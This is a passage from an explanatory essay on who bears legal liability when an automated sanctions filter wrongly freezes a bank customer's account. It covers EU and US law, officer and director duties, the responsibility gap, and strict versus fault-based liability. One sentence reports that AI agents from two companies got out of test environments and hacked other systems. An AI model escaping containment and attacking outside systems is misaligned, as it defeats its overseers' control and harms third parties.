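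None of this would get Samir his $18,000. The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and covers financial losses only when they result from one of these. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the same gap exists for AI agents that make payments. In October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

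Samir might do better against a German bank under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss caused by a breach of that law. A fully automated freeze without the safeguards that Article 22 requires could breach the GDPR. The bank could avoid paying only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the loss.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act does little to help victims, because its fines go to public authorities. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported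 on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### The officer who knew

If an investigator tells Maria Lopes, the chief compliance officer, in the second week that the tool is freezing the wrong accounts, her personal liability will depend largely on how she responds.

Barr Rosenberg co-founded the American investment firm AXA Rosenberg and developed the computer model it used to manage clients' money. The SEC (2011) charged him with securities fraud for concealing a significant error in the model's code. It said he learned of the error in June 2009, told colleagues to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately, and denied that there were any significant errors. According to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* (2011), he told the SEC's staff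 about the error in March 2010, after hearing that they were likely to inspect the firm. Clients, who lost $217 million, found out a month later.

Rosenberg agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Three of the firm's companies had already settled a separate case and shared a $25 million penalty, according to a database at NYU Law. The SEC (2012) later publicly credited another senior executive with substantial help in its investigation.

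The SEC charged Rosenberg with concealing a programming error, not with making it. If he had disclosed and corrected the error in June 2009, there would have been no concealment to punish. Lopes would be in a similarly strong position if she reported the fault on the day she heard of it. Investment advisers owe their clients a duty of candour that a bank may not owe to ordinary account holders. But she must not mislead regulators, and her duties to the bank require her to report the problem to her superiors. If she repaired the tool quietly, Samir and OFAC would still not know about the fault.

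Lopes could face penalties or lawsuits even if she concealed nothing. British and Australian regulators can act against senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps, and U.S. Bank's former risk officer paid $450,000 over caps on alerts that he had reportedly been warned about. The bank, or shareholders acting on its behalf, could also sue her. Since August 2022, Delaware companies have been able to protect some officers from damages for carelessness, but only when the claim belongs to shareholders personally rather than to the company.

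Her best defence would be a record that she asked for a test, or for money to pay for one, and that someone with more authority refused. Samir could probably sue her personally only if she took part in the wrong, for example by ordering staff to keep his account frozen after she learned of the mistake.

### The directors

Directors generally owe their duties to the bank, so Samir has no realistic claim against them. In Australia, ASIC could sue them, as it sued the directors of Star Entertainment. In the United States, the bank's shareholders might bring a derivative suit, but they would face several obstacles.

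A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must usually have owned shares when the wrong happened and still own them. He must first ask the board to sue, or explain in detail why asking would be futile. In Delaware, showing futility means alleging specific facts which suggest that at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. If the complaint is about poor oversight, those facts must point to bad faith under the *Caremark* standard. The shareholder must usually meet these requirements before he can demand documents or question witnesses in the lawsuit, which is why requests for the company's books and records matter so much. If he succeeds, the board can still appoint a committee of independent directors, which may investigate and ask the court to dismiss the case.

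If the bank's directors skimmed a report that said sanctions screening had "no issues", they were careless at worst, so a clause in a Delaware bank's charter could spare them from paying damages. British and Australian companies cannot excuse their directors in advance from liability for negligence. But a British court may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, and British shareholders need the court's permission to continue a derivative claim.

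Insurance protects directors further. A Delaware company cannot reimburse its directors for damages they owe in a derivative suit, because those damages are owed to the company itself, but it can buy insurance that covers them. Such policies typically exclude deliberate fraud once a court has finally established it, and may not cover fines. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. An honest but inattentive director is therefore unlikely to pay personally, though a lawsuit can still take years and damage the director's reputation.

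Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, reports that a shareholder, Phil Rosen, sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in a California federal court on 11 November 2026. Rosen alleges that they let Google build its AI on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices while assuring investors that its AI was responsible. The suit seeks damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay, and changes to how the board supervises compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

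Rosen calls this conduct bad faith and argues that earlier lawsuits against Google, including one filed in July 2023, put the defendants on notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026). Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the complaint accuses the board of ignoring red flags. No court has tested any of these allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by 29 November. A similar suit accuses Apple's leaders of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Its allegations warrant the same caution.

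The earlier lawsuits are weak evidence for Rosen's accusation that the directors adopted an unlawful strategy. A lawsuit by an author shows that the author thinks Google broke the law, but not that the directors thought so. Adopting such a strategy is much more serious than failing to notice a broken filter, because directors may not knowingly break the law even if it is profitable. To make a comparable claim, the bank's shareholders would need evidence such as minutes showing that the directors learned the filter was failing to catch sanctioned people and voted to leave it alone.

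### Can there be harm with nobody to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may follow rules that neither its maker nor its user wrote or could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame the maker or the user, and it makes no sense to punish the machine.

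Suppose the sanctions filter gradually learned from investigators' past decisions to treat a common Arabic surname as suspicious. No programmer wrote that rule, Lopes cannot see it, and the directors have never heard of it. Each of them controlled only a small part of what happened to Samir, so perhaps none of them deserves much blame.

One reply is that people control whether they use an unpredictable machine, even if they cannot control everything it does. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot excuse herself by saying she did not know which child it would bite. At the bank, people chose the filter, let it learn from old decisions and failed to check the result. They could have tested it on 100 invented innocent customers with Arabic names and 100 with English names, and compared how often it stopped each group. The philosopher Sven Nyholm likewise argues that automated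 systems usually work under human supervision, so responsibility belongs with the people who set their goals and can stop or change them.

This reply is convincing for most of the failures that regulators have punished, in which people left settings untested or ignored warnings, but it does not close the gap completely. If a bank tests its filter thoroughly and the filter still freezes an innocent account through an error that no reasonable test would have caught, nobody seems to be to blame. Insisting that someone always must be also risks putting the blame on a junior investigator in the "moral crumple zone".

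But blame is only one kind of responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish it from the duty to explain a decision and the duty to prevent harm. Even a blameless bank could owe Samir an explanation. It could also owe him money, because it chose to use the filter and benefits from it, and he had no say.

### Which rule would make a bank test its tools?

American companies are already liable for many wrongs that their employees commit at work. But if a program causes harm and no employee did anything wrong, the company may not be liable. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes treating algorithms much like employees when a company controls them and benefits from them. This would make it easier to hold the company itself responsible. Samir's bank, for example, could not escape liability by proving that all its staff had behaved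 well.

John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), consider future companies run largely by software. Because the threat of personal liability is of little use if no human manages the business, they favour strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm it causes whether or not anyone was careless. They would combine this with insurance in case the company has too little money to pay.

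These proposals would give a bank different reasons to test. Suppose a $30,000 test reduces the yearly chance of a failure like January's from 4% to 1%, and such a failure costs customers $5 million. The test saves customers an average of $150,000 a year, and under strict liability the bank would save the same amount in compensation, so it would gain by testing. A director who is liable only for bad faith gains almost nothing from the test, and a bad result might increase the risk of liability, because it is a red flag that the director must not ignore. The ordinary duty of care creates a better incentive, since a court may ask why the directors never requested a test, but charter protection and insurance weaken that incentive.

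Strict liability can also discourage useful tools if it applies only to software. Suppose the bank's clerks wrongly freeze 300 accounts a year, while a new tool would wrongly freeze 120. Each mistake costs a customer $2,000, and carelessness causes a third of the mistakes in either case.

| | Clerks | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses | $600,000 | $240,000 |
| Bank pays, if liable only for carelessness | $200,000 | $80,000 |
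| Bank pays, if strictly liable for the tool but not for clerks | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Bank pays, if strictly liable for both | $600,000 | $240,000 |

If strict liability applied only to the tool, the bank would pay $40,000 more a year in compensation for adopting a tool that spares 180 customers. The law professor Ryan Abbott raised a similar concern in 2018 and proposed judging automated systems that are safer than people under the ordinary rules of negligence. An advantage of Diamantis's approach is that it also treats clerks and algorithms alike. But a court would have to decide when what software did was bad enough to count as a wrong. That is easy if the filter froze an account because of a customer's surname, but much harder if it weighed 200 variables and was slightly too cautious.

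An insurer could charge less to a bank with good test results, which would reward testing even in years when nothing went wrong. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could hold back the use of AI agents if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

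Liability should also avoid punishing people who lacked control. When a company pays, the cost falls on shareholders, who had no more control over the January update than Samir did. But each shareholder usually loses only a little, and together they can replace the directors. A fine or a ban can end one person's career, so it should require proof that the person knew about the problem, or had the power and a good reason to find out. Fault-based liability protects people who lacked control better than either proposal does. But it compensates Samir poorly, because his loss is the same whether or not anyone was at fault.

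The two kinds of liability can therefore work together. A bank could owe compensation for every account it wrongly froze, whether a clerk or a program made the mistake, while regulators punished individuals who hid a fault or ignored one they could have fixed. US sanctions law would have to change, because its good-faith protection now discourages claims like Samir's. Banks would pass some of the cost on to customers in higher fees, though a bank that tested its filter well would have less to pass on.
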